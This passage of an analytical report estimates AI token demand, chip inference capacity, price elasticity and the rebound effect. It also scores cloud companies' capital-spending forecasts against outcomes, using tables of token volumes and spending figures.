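| Google, all products | May 2026 | 3,100 | Search, apps, business customers and software developers |
| Google, API only | Third quarter of 2026 | 1,400 | Requests to Google's own models from other companies' software |
| China, all providers | June 2025 | 900 | Official national estimate |
| ByteDance | December 2025 | 1,500 | Its Doubao models |
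| OpenRouter | Average for 2025 | 8 or more | Requests passed to other companies' models |
| Meta | One month, reported by May 2026 | 60 | Use by its 85,000 employees |
| World | Reported by May 2026 | 13,000 | Estimate for all providers |

Adding these figures together would count many tokens twice. A request that reaches Google's Gemini model through OpenRouter can appear in both companies' totals, and ByteDance's tokens are part of China's total. If Meta's employees used another company's model, that company would count the same tokens too.

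The tokens also take different amounts of computing to process. Meta's total includes both the tokens its models read and the tokens they write, and Epoch AI thinks Google's very probably does too. Reading a token usually takes less chip time than writing one. A small model that summarizes search results may need a tenth as much arithmetic per token as a large model that writes software. The Decoder therefore described Google's total as mostly a measure of computing effort, not of practical use, but it is a rough measure even of computing effort.

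Growth within a single series is more informative, as long as the company keeps its definition the same. Epoch AI says that Google's total and Exponential View's have both grown about 10x a year. The Decoder's figures suggest slower growth for Google, a little over sixfold from below 490 trillion in May 2025 to 3,100 trillion a year later. Google's total more than doubled between May and June 2025 but rose by only a third in the next four months, so a forecast that extended the first jump would have been far too high.

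ByteDance's reported usage tripled from 16.4 trillion tokens a day in May 2025 to more than 50 trillion that December. Google's API traffic grew 4.6x in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

### Wider adoption

The number of AI users has grown much more slowly than the number of tokens processed. Google's Gemini app had 650 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025 and more than a billion a year later, an increase of 54%. In the last three months of that period, its user count grew about 5%, while API traffic rose 40%.

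People also seem to be using the app more often. Google's chief executive said that the app's daily users had tripled in a year (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). A forecast based on monthly users would miss this growth, because someone who opens the app once a month counts the same as someone who opens it every day.

Businesses can increase their usage by much more. Nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers each processed more than a trillion tokens in the year to July 2026, according to Pichai. A company that connects a model to its software can generate requests without anyone typing them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) quotes Vlad Galabov, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, as saying that demand "is limited by how many bots we decide to spin".

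Adoption can still grow among the heaviest users. In a 2025 survey cited by Epoch AI, about 47% of software developers said they used AI daily. If all developers did, at the same intensity, their usage would about double. Differences in how much each person uses AI matter much more. Meta's 60 trillion tokens come to about 24 million per employee per day, though most of those tokens are probably input to models rather than output.

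### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. The user may never see these steps, but chips still have to produce every token in them. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and reasoning models soon had the top scores on most of the difficult tests.

A task can become more expensive even if each token costs less. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens models used on standard tests by the price per token. They found that the cost of running the most capable models on a test rose 3x to 18x a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles.

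Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the improvement in scores was associated with higher spending. On a test of graduate-level science questions, scores improved about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of running the test constant. Higher spending mattered much less for programming and mathematics. Some of the progress in AI therefore required more compute per answer, so customers who wanted the best answers used more compute even if they asked no more questions.

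A planner in early 2024 would have had trouble foreseeing that models would begin to write thousands of extra tokens before answering, because nothing in past growth in users and requests pointed to it. Later token counts don't show how much this added to usage, since Google's totals don't separate reasoning from the final answer.

### Coding agents and longer inputs

A coding agent uses a model to search files, run commands and edit a program until the model determines that the task is finished. The agent calls the model again after each step. As *FlowPlan* (2026) explains, each call includes the conversation so far, so the model processes the early parts many times.

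Each call an agent makes processes all the earlier text again, so total input tokens grow faster than the number of calls. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each call adds 2,000. Ten calls process 190,000 input tokens in total. Forty calls process 1.96 million, about ten times as many.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared three kinds of programming task. On average, an agent used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single reasoning question, and 1,200 times as many as a coding chat. If one in a thousand coding chats became an agent task, total token use would more than double.

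Compute would rise by less than token use because of caching, which lets a provider store the results of processing earlier text and reuse them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of agents that repair software, reports one measurement in which stored text made up 96% of all input. At that share, if reusing a token took a tenth of the computation of processing a new one, a million input tokens would need as much computation as 136,000 new ones. A compute forecast based only on the growth in agents' tokens would then be far too high.

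Longer inputs increase the computing power needed per token, because a model has to relate each new token to everything before it. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that requests averaged about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens, according to Epoch AI. Coding agents' requests averaged around 25,000 input tokens. In Epoch AI's model of the world's newest Nvidia chips, output falls by a factor of 40 when inputs lengthen from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. Each request then has only about 14 times as many tokens, so the average token takes nearly three times as much chip time.

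Outsiders can't easily tell how quickly agents are spreading. Alderson used commits, the saved changes to programs on the website GitHub, as a rough indicator. In early 2026 they were growing about 14x a year, or nearly doubling every quarter. Alderson also guessed that Anthropic's inference demand was growing tenfold every quarter, but the GitHub figures don't support a rate that high. Commits are a crude measure, though, because an agent may use a few thousand tokens or several million to produce one.

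### How much cheaper tokens have become

The median list price of a million input tokens fell about 4x a year, from about $30 in early 2023 to less than $0.50 in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). But the median gives unused models the same weight as popular ones, so it can fall even when customers pay the same as before.

Customers on OpenRouter moved to better models in 2025 instead of paying less for the old ones. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price customers paid stayed fairly constant during 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Some of the best models became more expensive in 2026. Tunguz noted in *There's not enough AI* that Anthropic launched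 Fable 5 in July at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5.

Gundlach and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing models with the same test scores. The price of a given score fell by 5x to 10x a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Part of that fall came from cheaper chips and from competition, which reduced profit margins. To remove the effect of competition, they considered only models that anyone can download and run, which providers have to sell close to cost. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a reduction of about 3x a year from better models and software.

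This 3x is the most useful figure for counting chips, but it is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.5x to 6.8x for a closely related estimate. The 3x is the fall in computation for a whole task, so it already includes both fewer tokens per task and less computation per token. Multiplying it by a separate saving from shorter answers would count that saving twice.

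### The rebound effect

When AI becomes cheaper, people use more of it, which cancels some or all of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. If usage grows so much that total consumption rises, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. With constant elasticity, cutting the price by a factor *k* multiplies the number of tokens sold by *k*^*e*. If the price fell because each token needs 1/*k* as much computation, total compute changes by

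*k*^*e* × 1/*k* = *k*^(*e* − 1).

Compute therefore rises only if *e* is greater than 1. At exactly 1, the additional usage cancels the saving completely.

That result assumes that only the price changes, but demand also grows because models improve and more people adopt them. In the example at the start of this section, tokens rise 10x while compute per token falls to a third, so compute rises 3.3x whatever the elasticity is. The elasticity determines how much compute would have grown without the efficiency gain, as the last column shows for the same example.

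| Elasticity *e* | Change in tokens from a threefold price cut alone | Change in compute from the price cut alone | Growth in compute if efficiency had not improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7x | 0.6x | 5.8x |
| 1 | 3x | 1x | 3.3x |
| 1.5 | 5.2x | 1.7x | 1.9x |
| 2 | 9x | 3x | 1.1x |

News reports often don't separate growth caused by lower prices from growth caused by better models. Fortune (2026) reported that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023 and that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called this an example of the Jevons paradox. But spending could have doubled even with a price elasticity of 0.5, if better models brought in enough new work.

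The formula also depends on savings reaching customers. During a shortage, a developer that learns to serve twice as many requests per chip may keep its prices unchanged and serve people it had been turning away. The efficiency gain then reduces the shortage, but the developer still uses all its chips. Google may have been in this position in July 2026, when Pichai said that the cost of its AI search responses had reached a new low but that the company was still short of supply.

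### Estimates of the elasticity

Demirer and colleagues estimated *e* from daily prices on OpenRouter, where several companies often run the same downloadable model. They compared changes in each company's price with changes in its usage, so differences between models could not distort the result. Their preferred estimate is 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

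The number is probably lower for the whole market. Customers can easily switch between two companies selling the same model, so a price cut by one attracts usage from the other. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper providers automatically. Demirer and colleagues concluded that a Jevons paradox was unlikely in the short run but did not rule one out over several years, because companies need time to find uses for cheaper AI. An estimate in the newsletter *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, also from OpenRouter data, is almost exactly 1.

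OpenAI discounted two of its models in the summer of 2026. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that customers paid about 60% less for Terra and 90% less for Luna during most of the offer. Daily usage rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, which implies elasticities of about 1.9 and 1.1.

They are poor estimates of *e* for AI as a whole. About three quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from OpenAI's competitors, and most of the rest from OpenAI's other models. Both models had also been on sale for less than three weeks when the discount began, so their usage would probably have grown anyway. After the discount ended, daily usage was 38% higher than the average during it, even though the price had risen. Customers were still paying less than at launch, because OpenAI had permanently cut its list prices during the discount.

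The available estimates therefore leave it uncertain whether the effect is positive or negative. Customers' behavior over one or two years matters more to a developer choosing how many chips to order, but nobody has measured it directly.

### Research and training

In training, by contrast, developers mostly use efficiency gains to build better models. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5x a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), even though the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling.

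*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better methods reduced the training compute needed for a given capability by about 6x a year. The paper combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale. Within a family of models trained by the same method, capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, by an average of 0.168 points each time compute is multiplied by *e* (about 2.718). Leading models also gained 0.297 points a year that additional compute could not explain. Matching that gain through compute alone would take 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77 such multiplications, and *e*^1.77 is about 6.

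The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had only three families of models, all from Meta, from which to estimate the slope, and their results range from no reduction to 50x a year. Progress may also be less steady than an annual rate suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributed 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older type of network to the Transformer, the design language models now use. It found much smaller gains for small models. Planners can't count on another change that large before they next order chips.

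Reducing the compute needed for inference can require more training. A developer can train a small model for longer, or train it on a larger model's answers, until it performs as well as a bigger one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times as much training compute can cut inference compute by about a factor of 10. Suppose a model takes 1 unit of compute to train and would take 100 units to serve. Spending 10 units on training could reduce serving to 10 units, for a total of 20 instead of 101. At the high end of the estimate, training would take 100 units and the total would be 110, slightly more than before. The extra training reduces total compute only for a model that many people will use.

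Agents add to research demand because they use tokens when they write code or analyse results, and because they can start experiments that need their own chips. AI companies have nearly doubled their staff each year, according to figures the same paper cites, and until recently a person had to prepare every experiment. An agent can prepare experiments overnight and run as many as its developer allows.

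Meta's 60 trillion tokens are one of the few public signs of how much AI developers' own staff use models. Another is Pichai's statement that, with help from Google's coding agents, a team working on the Chrome browser planned to finish a two-year project in three months. Neither figure shows how much compute went to AI research. Companies may also classify an agent's work as either inference or research, so part of the growth in one category could come from a change in accounting.

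### DeepSeek and the case for lower demand

In January 2025, investors briefly expected efficiency to reduce the need for chips after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 in many tests at a small fraction of the price. DeepSeek had said that training V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

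The $5.6 million covered only the final training run. DeepSeek multiplied the run's 2.8 million chip-hours by a rental price of $2 an hour, and said that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Comparing the figure with other developers' total spending therefore exaggerated DeepSeek's advantage, although the model was still cheap to train and run.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded to the news by invoking the Jevons paradox. Microsoft rents out computing power, so he had an interest in that view, but demand did keep growing. By July 2025 Nvidia was worth more than before the fall. The world's stock of AI chips tripled during the year, but this is weak evidence about DeepSeek's effect because buyers had ordered many of those chips earlier. OpenAI's emergency purchases in 2025 are better evidence, since they met demand that appeared after R1's release. R1 may even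 have increased demand, because it gave many people their first free access to a model that writes long chains of reasoning.

Events after January 2025 do not prove that cheaper AI increased the use of compute, because coding agents improved in the same year and brought in work that might have come even at the old prices. More efficient software is also probably one reason Anthropic's revenue grew so much faster than its cost of serving customers.

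The case for lower demand is strongest for ordinary questions. Demirer and colleagues found that most tokens on OpenRouter came from models well below the best available, which suggests that many customers don't need the most capable ones. As small models improve, these customers can get the same answers with fewer chips, or on their own devices without a data centre. Developers had downloaded Google's Gemma models, some of which run on a laptop or phone, more than 900 million times by July 2026. Alderson found one Gemma model impressive for programming, though not quite good enough to replace larger models.

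Inference compute shrinks only if computation per token falls faster than the number of tokens grows. Google's API traffic grew 4.6x in a year, while the best estimate of the efficiency gain is about 3x, so compute would have grown by about half. The estimate's 90% interval includes a gain of 4.6x, so a fall is possible. But the estimate is for models of constant quality, and customers offset part of that gain when they switch to better models or give their work to agents.

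## Estimating whether the world's chips can meet demand for tokens

The supply of tokens is easier to estimate than the demand, because manufacturers publish their chips' speeds and analysts know roughly how many chips have been sold. In May 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI calculated how many tokens per second the newest Nvidia chips could generate if they all ran the same model. They compared that figure with demand and concluded that a "compute crunch" was probably near. Their article is part of a series that Epoch AI describes as informal and as the views of its authors.

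The calculation covers two kinds of Nvidia rack, the GB200 and the GB300, each with 72 linked chips. Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks by the end of 2025. The calculation is for racks running Kimi K2.6, the most capable model that anyone could download at the time. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 32 billion of them for each token.

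### Reading the input and writing the output

Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the whole input at once and store intermediate results for every token in a "KV cache" to avoid recomputing them. In the second, called decode, the chips generate the output one token at a time, reading the cache at each step.

In both stages, the chips have to do arithmetic and move numbers from memory to the circuits that do it. They can do both at the same time, so each stage takes roughly as long as the slower of the two tasks.

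Arithmetic speed limits the reading stage, because the chips load the parameters once and apply them to thousands of tokens. Memory speed limits the writing stage, because the chips reload all the parameters for every new token and do little arithmetic with them each time. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) describes the stages the same way and adds that a burst of new inputs can delay answers already in progress, which is a reason to give each stage its own group of chips.

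An operator can make writing much more efficient by serving many users together, because loading the parameters once then produces a token for each user. The number of users served together is the batch size, *B*.

### The calculation for one rack

A GB200 rack can do 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and read 576 terabytes a second from memory. Suppose every user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back.

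- Arithmetic for reading: each token needs a multiplication and an addition for each of the 32 billion active parameters, or 64 billion operations. For 8,000 tokens that takes 0.7 milliseconds (ms). Comparing the tokens with one another brings the total to about 1 ms per user.
- Memory for reading: the parameters take up 500 gigabytes, which the rack loads in 0.9 ms. Saving the cache adds almost nothing.
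- Memory for writing: loading the parameters 1,000 times takes 868 ms, however many users there are. Each user's cache is about 280 megabytes, and reading it 1,000 times adds 0.5 ms per user.
- Arithmetic for writing: about 0.5 ms per user.

The rack can read new users' inputs with the arithmetic capacity that writing leaves idle, a technique called chunked prefill. The time to serve a whole batch, in milliseconds, is then the larger of total arithmetic and total memory time:

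max(1.5*B*, 869 + 0.5*B*).

Memory and arithmetic take equal time at 869 users. With 100 users, memory is the limit, and the rack generates 100,000 tokens in 919 ms, or 109,000 a second. Adding users raises that rate because they share the time spent loading the parameters. Beyond 869 users, arithmetic is the limit, and the rack generates 1,000 tokens every 1.5 ms, or 667,000 a second, so adding more users slows each user's answers without raising the total rate.

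These numbers are rounded, and Epoch AI puts the time for the arithmetic of writing at 0.3 ms in one place and 0.5 ms in another. The lower figure would move the crossover to about 1,090 users and the ceiling to 769,000 tokens a second.

Providers also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. This roughly triples the speed of generating tokens when memory is the limit, and multiplies total output by 1.6 to 2. It can't raise the maximum output set by how fast the chips do arithmetic. After accounting for this and some finer details, Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 rack can produce about 610,000 tokens a second, and all the racks together about 36 billion.

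### Correcting for real performance

Chips in use fall short of their published speeds. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 runs of Kimi K2.5 from InferenceX, a public benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis that measures how fast different chips serve models. K2.5 seems to have the same design as K2.6. The formulas fit the runs best when they assumed that chips reached 65% of their published arithmetic speed and 30% of their published memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 ms per token.

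That lowers the estimate for a GB200 rack to about 400,000 tokens a second. Almost all of the reduction comes from slower arithmetic, since 65% of 610,000 is 397,000. The poor memory speed matters less because arithmetic is the limit when the batch is large enough.

The estimate depends on full racks, for which the correction is least certain. Before correction, the formulas overestimated speed in the benchmark runs by a factor of five on average. The error was smaller in the fastest runs, but even those used systems much smaller than a 72-chip rack. If full racks had the average error, the world total would be about 7 billion tokens a second instead of 20 billion.

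Formulas based on published speeds can also be too pessimistic. In SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, the newer GB300 rack ran a 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model up to 2.83 times as fast as the GB200 rack, although its arithmetic is only 1.5 times as fast and its memory is no faster. The GB300 rack has more memory, which allows more efficient ways of dividing the model among the chips.

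### Why input length matters so much

At 400,000 tokens a second each, the 27,000 GB200 racks could generate 10.8 billion tokens a second. The GB300 racks bring the total to about 20 billion. Epoch AI repeated the calculation for longer inputs, keeping the output at 1,000 tokens.

| Input per request | World output (tokens a second) |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens, typical of general use | 20 billion |
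| 25,000 tokens, typical of coding agents | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens, a long agent session | 500 million |

The input in the bottom row is 16 times as long as in the top row. The arithmetic with the model's parameters also grows 16-fold, from 0.7 ms per user to 11 ms. The chips also compare each token with all the earlier ones, and this work grows with the square of the input's length. It therefore rises 256-fold, from 0.2–0.3 ms to 50–75 ms. Each request then needs roughly 40 to 60 times as much arithmetic in total but still produces only 1,000 tokens, which is consistent with the 40-fold fall in output.

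Lengthening the input from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens cuts output by a factor of 3.3, enough to cancel about a year of growth in the world's chips. NVIDIA, citing OpenRouter's usage data, says the average request's input grew roughly fourfold.

The figure for long inputs is probably too low, however, because Epoch AI treated every request as new. An agent mostly sends text that the provider has already processed, and one measurement mentioned earlier put the reused share at 96%. Reusing that work would remove more than nine tenths of the arithmetic for processing input, making memory speed the limit. By Epoch AI's figures, the cache for 128,000 tokens takes up 4.5 gigabytes. Reading it 1,000 times, once for each token written, would take a rack 26 ms at 30% of full memory speed. A rack could therefore write at most 38,000 tokens a second, and all 48,000 racks about 1.8 billion. Requiring quick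 answers would lower that figure and speculative decoding would raise it, but it is well above 500 million. SemiAnalysis has since added a benchmark based on agents' actual traffic, which should give a better estimate than single requests can.

### When demand would overtake capacity

Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, based on the roughly 14 million software developers who use AI daily. The low end, which is closer to 160 million before rounding, assumes that each developer uses as much as Meta's employees do. The high end assumes that each developer spends $300 a day on Kimi, which is the full limit Apple reportedly sets for some of its engineers. The same money would buy about 800 million tokens a second with Claude Opus 4.7, which is more expensive.

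Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about 10x a year and chip capacity about 3.4x. The 3.4x is the growth in the chips' total arithmetic speed. Their total memory speed was growing 4.1x a year, which Epoch AI calculated by multiplying shipments of each chip by its memory speed. In the long run, the slower-growing of the two limits how fast capacity can grow.

If capacity is now *S* and demand is *D*, they will be equal after

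ln(*S*/*D*) / ln(10/3.4) years.

The table counts from spring 2026 and uses chips sold by the end of 2025, to allow time for installation.

| Input length | Capacity (billion tokens a second) | Demand (billion tokens a second) | Capacity divided by demand | Years until demand overtakes capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 | 0.2 | 100 | 4.3 |
| 8,000 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 25,000 | 6 | 0.2 | 30 | 3.2 |
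| 25,000 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 128,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 128,000 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.125 | Already has |

A hundredfold surplus would thus last just over four years, but the later dates are hard to believe. If demand grew tenfold a year for 4.3 years, it would rise from 200 million tokens a second to about 3.7 trillion, or 450 tokens a second for each person on Earth. Growth would almost certainly slow before then.

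In most rows, the world had plenty of capacity while Anthropic was limiting its customers' usage. Epoch AI found that the newest Nvidia chips alone could have served all the world's tokens with Kimi at the two shorter input lengths. But Anthropic's customers wanted larger models, often at the same times of day, and other companies held most of the chips.

### Which chips and which models

The racks in the calculation held only about 40% of the world's AI computing power. If the remaining chips were equally good at inference, capacity would be 2.5 times as large and each crossing would come about 10 months later. But the calculation assumes that every chip serves customers day and night, while many are used to train models, run experiments or choose advertisements. Epoch AI thinks that most of the world's AI compute is not used for leading AI models. If half of all computing power went to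 inference, capacity would be only 1.25 times the estimate and each crossing would come two or three months later.

The choice of Kimi makes a bigger difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much as Kimi per output token in May. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI kept half of its price as profit and that Kimi was sold close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5 about 3.75 times as expensive to run. If everyone wanted a model like GPT-5.5, capacity at 25,000 input tokens would be 1.6 billion tokens a second instead of 6 billion, and every crossing would come 1.2 years sooner.

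The demand figures have the opposite problem, since they count tokens from small and large models alike. Suppose a large model generates all 100 tokens in one year. The next year there are 1,000, of which the large model generates 200 and a model needing a tenth as much computation per token generates 800. The number of tokens has grown tenfold, but the computation has grown only 2.8-fold, more slowly than capacity. This could be happening at Google, where search summaries account for many of the tokens.

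Gains in efficiency could narrow the gap. The previous section's best estimate was that better models and software reduce the computation needed for a given task about threefold a year. If all of that saving came from less computation per token, tenfold growth in tokens would need only 3.3 times as much computing power, which is about what chip growth provides. But some of the saving comes from using fewer tokens, which the token counts already reflect, so efficiency reduces the need for computing power by less than this.

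But chip growth may be slower than 3.4x. At the recent pace of sales that Juniewicz and You found, the total would grow only about 2.7x in 2026. The table's 1.5-year estimate for when demand overtakes supply would then fall to 1.2 years.

Prices also keep demand from rising far above capacity. If customers wanted twice as many tokens as the chips could produce, sellers could raise prices until demand fell by half. At the price elasticity of 1.1 that Demirer and colleagues estimated, an increase of about 90% would be enough. A worldwide shortage might therefore mainly make tokens from the best models expensive, leading many customers to switch to smaller models. Epoch AI expected this too, and thought ordinary users would lose little because small models were improving quickly.

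### Faster growth in capacity for agents

In its May estimate, Epoch AI expected capacity for long and short inputs to grow at almost the same rate as arithmetic speed. Its later work suggests that capacity has been growing faster than it assumed, at least for agents. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Li reported in November that capacity for agents, measured by this index, grew 4.6x in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic speed grew 2.6x.

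If demand grows 10x a year and capacity grows 3.4x, the ratio of demand to capacity rises 2.9-fold a year. If capacity grows 4.6x, the ratio still rises 2.2-fold a year, but every crossing in the table comes about 39% later, so 1.5 years becomes 2.1 and 4.3 becomes 5.9. Raw arithmetic speed alone, growing 2.6x a year, would have made the ratio rise 3.8-fold a year.

One year of 4.6x growth may not be a trend, because new racks that link more chips or have more memory can raise the index in a single jump. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes that uses of agents differ greatly in how much arithmetic they need for each unit of memory speed, so no single index can be right for all of them.

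The estimate of 10x growth in demand is no more certain. Google's API traffic grew 4.6x in the year to the third quarter of 2026, the same as capacity for agents. If that were typical, capacity would have grown as much as demand. But Google said it was short of supply, so demand from its customers probably grew more than its traffic did.

### The possibility of a glut

About four months after the May article, another Epoch AI estimate raised the opposite concern. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027. They based this on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which they consider the bottleneck in chip production. Those chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once on the best models. Running continuously, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million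 full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

If only 20% of that computing power served paying customers, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. If leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The capacity serving customers at that point would then be able to bring in 2.6 to 5.3 times that revenue.

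Not all of the chips will be running by then, because data centres take time to build. Li and Bye also valued the capacity at today's prices, though the price of a given level of performance has been falling. But their estimate and the one from May differ mainly in whether they measure demand by tokens, which were growing about tenfold a year, or by revenue, which was growing about fivefold. Revenue matters because a developer that borrows to buy chips has to repay the loan from it.

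## Published forecasts scored against outcomes

It is too early to check Epoch AI's warnings of a compute crunch and a possible glut, but many older forecasts can now be compared with outcomes. The sample includes forecasts, accurate or not, that have a number, a publication date and a later figure for the same quantity. For companies that forecast regularly, it includes the first and last forecast for each year, or every forecast in a series. If the outcome is still unknown, the score is provisional and uses the latest revision.

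The rule excludes an undated Voronoi chart that projected $315 billion of capital spending by four cloud companies in 2025. They spent far more, but without a date one can't tell whether the forecast was bad or just old. The choice of companies is less neutral than the rule, because Nvidia is in the sample for having become the largest seller of AI chips, and companies that do unexpectedly well have usually beaten their own forecasts.

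### Cloud companies' spending guidance

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft tell investors how much they expect to spend on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets. The 2026 figures below are from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), and the others are from the companies' quarterly statements. Where a company gave a range, the ratio uses the midpoint.

| Company and year | First figure ($ billion) | Last or latest figure | Outcome | Ratio to first figure | Ratio to last figure |
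|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta 2024 | 30–35 | 38–40 | 39.2 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Alphabet 2024 | 48 or more | – | 52.5 | 1.09 or less | – |
| Amazon 2024 | 75 | 75 | 78 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Meta 2025 | 60–65 | 70–72 | 72.2 | 1.16 | 1.02 |
| Alphabet 2025 | 75 | 91–93 | 91.4 | 1.22 | 0.99 |
| Amazon 2025 | 105 | 125 | 128 | 1.22 | 1.03 |
| Meta 2026 | 115–135 | 135–145 | Not yet known | 1.12 so far | – |
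| Alphabet 2026 | 175–185 | 195–205 | Not yet known | 1.11 so far | – |
| Amazon 2026 | 200 | 220 | Not yet known | 1.10 so far | – |
| Microsoft 2026 | 175 | 170 | Not yet known | 0.97 so far | – |

Guidance given around the start of the year was 16% to 22% too low, while guidance given in the autumn was within 4% of the outcome. Alphabet's and Amazon's first figures for 2024 look more accurate partly because they came later, in April and October.

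Microsoft gave no comparable figures for 2024 and 2025. In July 2025 it said its spending would grow more slowly in the fiscal year that was starting, but three months later it said growth would speed up. Its $170 billion figure must refer to calendar 2026, although 金融界's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长* (2026) reports it alongside remarks about the fiscal year that ends in June 2027. Microsoft spent $45 billion in the September quarter and expected to spend more than $50 billion in the next. A fiscal-year total of $170 billion would leave less than $75 billion for the second half, when Microsoft expects spending to accelerate.

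Some of the 2026 figures may turn out too high. Meta spent $85.8 billion in the first nine months, so it needs to spend $49 billion to $59 billion in the last three to reach its figure. The most it has spent in a quarter so far is $34.9 billion. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter and needs to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth.

Meta's guidance was also much too high just before the boom. In October 2022 it expected to spend $34 billion to $39 billion in 2023, but it spent about $28 billion, or 0.77 times the midpoint. It had cut its plans for ordinary servers and redesigned its data centres for AI, which delayed some construction. Its guidance for 2024 was too low by a fifth.

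### Spending as a decision

Alphabet decides how much it spends, so it could have made its $75 billion forecast for 2025 come true by refusing to order anything more. A company's spending guidance is therefore partly a forecast and partly a plan. The company can raise it because customers want more, because a competitor has raised its own, or because investors have become more tolerant of spending.

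According to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025), Meta said in October 2025 that its compute needs had grown, "including versus our own expectations last quarter". This is unusually direct evidence of a forecasting error. Meta hadn't finished its capacity plans for 2026, so it was describing its needs and not just a larger budget.

Price changes make the dollar figures harder to interpret. *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that Meta cited the cost of components and data centres when it raised its 2026 guidance by $10 billion in the spring. *Hyperscaler Earnings Takeaways Q1 2026* (TechInsights, 2026) attributed part of the general increase to supply constraints, particularly in memory chips. If prices explained all of Meta's increase, its forecast of how much computing equipment it needed could have been right.

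Late deliveries lower the ratio of actual to forecast spending. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the September 2026 quarter after forecasting more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*), so the ratio is at most 0.90. But revenue at Azure, its cloud business, grew 48%, faster than analysts had expected. Microsoft blamed delays in capacity from other companies when it cut its forecast for the year. It counts many leased data centres as capital spending when the lease begins, so a building that opens late lowers the total even if customers are waiting for it.

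Microsoft's forecasts of when its capacity shortage would end come closer to testing whether it understood demand. In January 2025 its finance chief, Amy Hood, expected supply to roughly match near-term demand by the end of June. In April she said Microsoft would still be short of capacity after June. In July Microsoft expected the shortage to last at least until the end of December, and in October at least until June 2026.

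The expected end of the shortage slipped by a year in nine months. These are four versions of one forecast, so they count as one error, not three. Hood attributed much of the delay to rising demand, although a shortage can also last longer because new data centres open late.

### Analysts' consensus

Analysts who cover these companies publish their own spending estimates, and the average is called the consensus. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (December 2025) reported that forecasts for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had passed $600 billion for 2026. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* now puts 2026 spending at $777 billion, provisionally up to 1.3 times the December forecast. The two figures may define spending differently, but the four companies other than Oracle expect to spend at least $720 billion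 in total, so the December forecast was almost certainly too low by a fifth or more.

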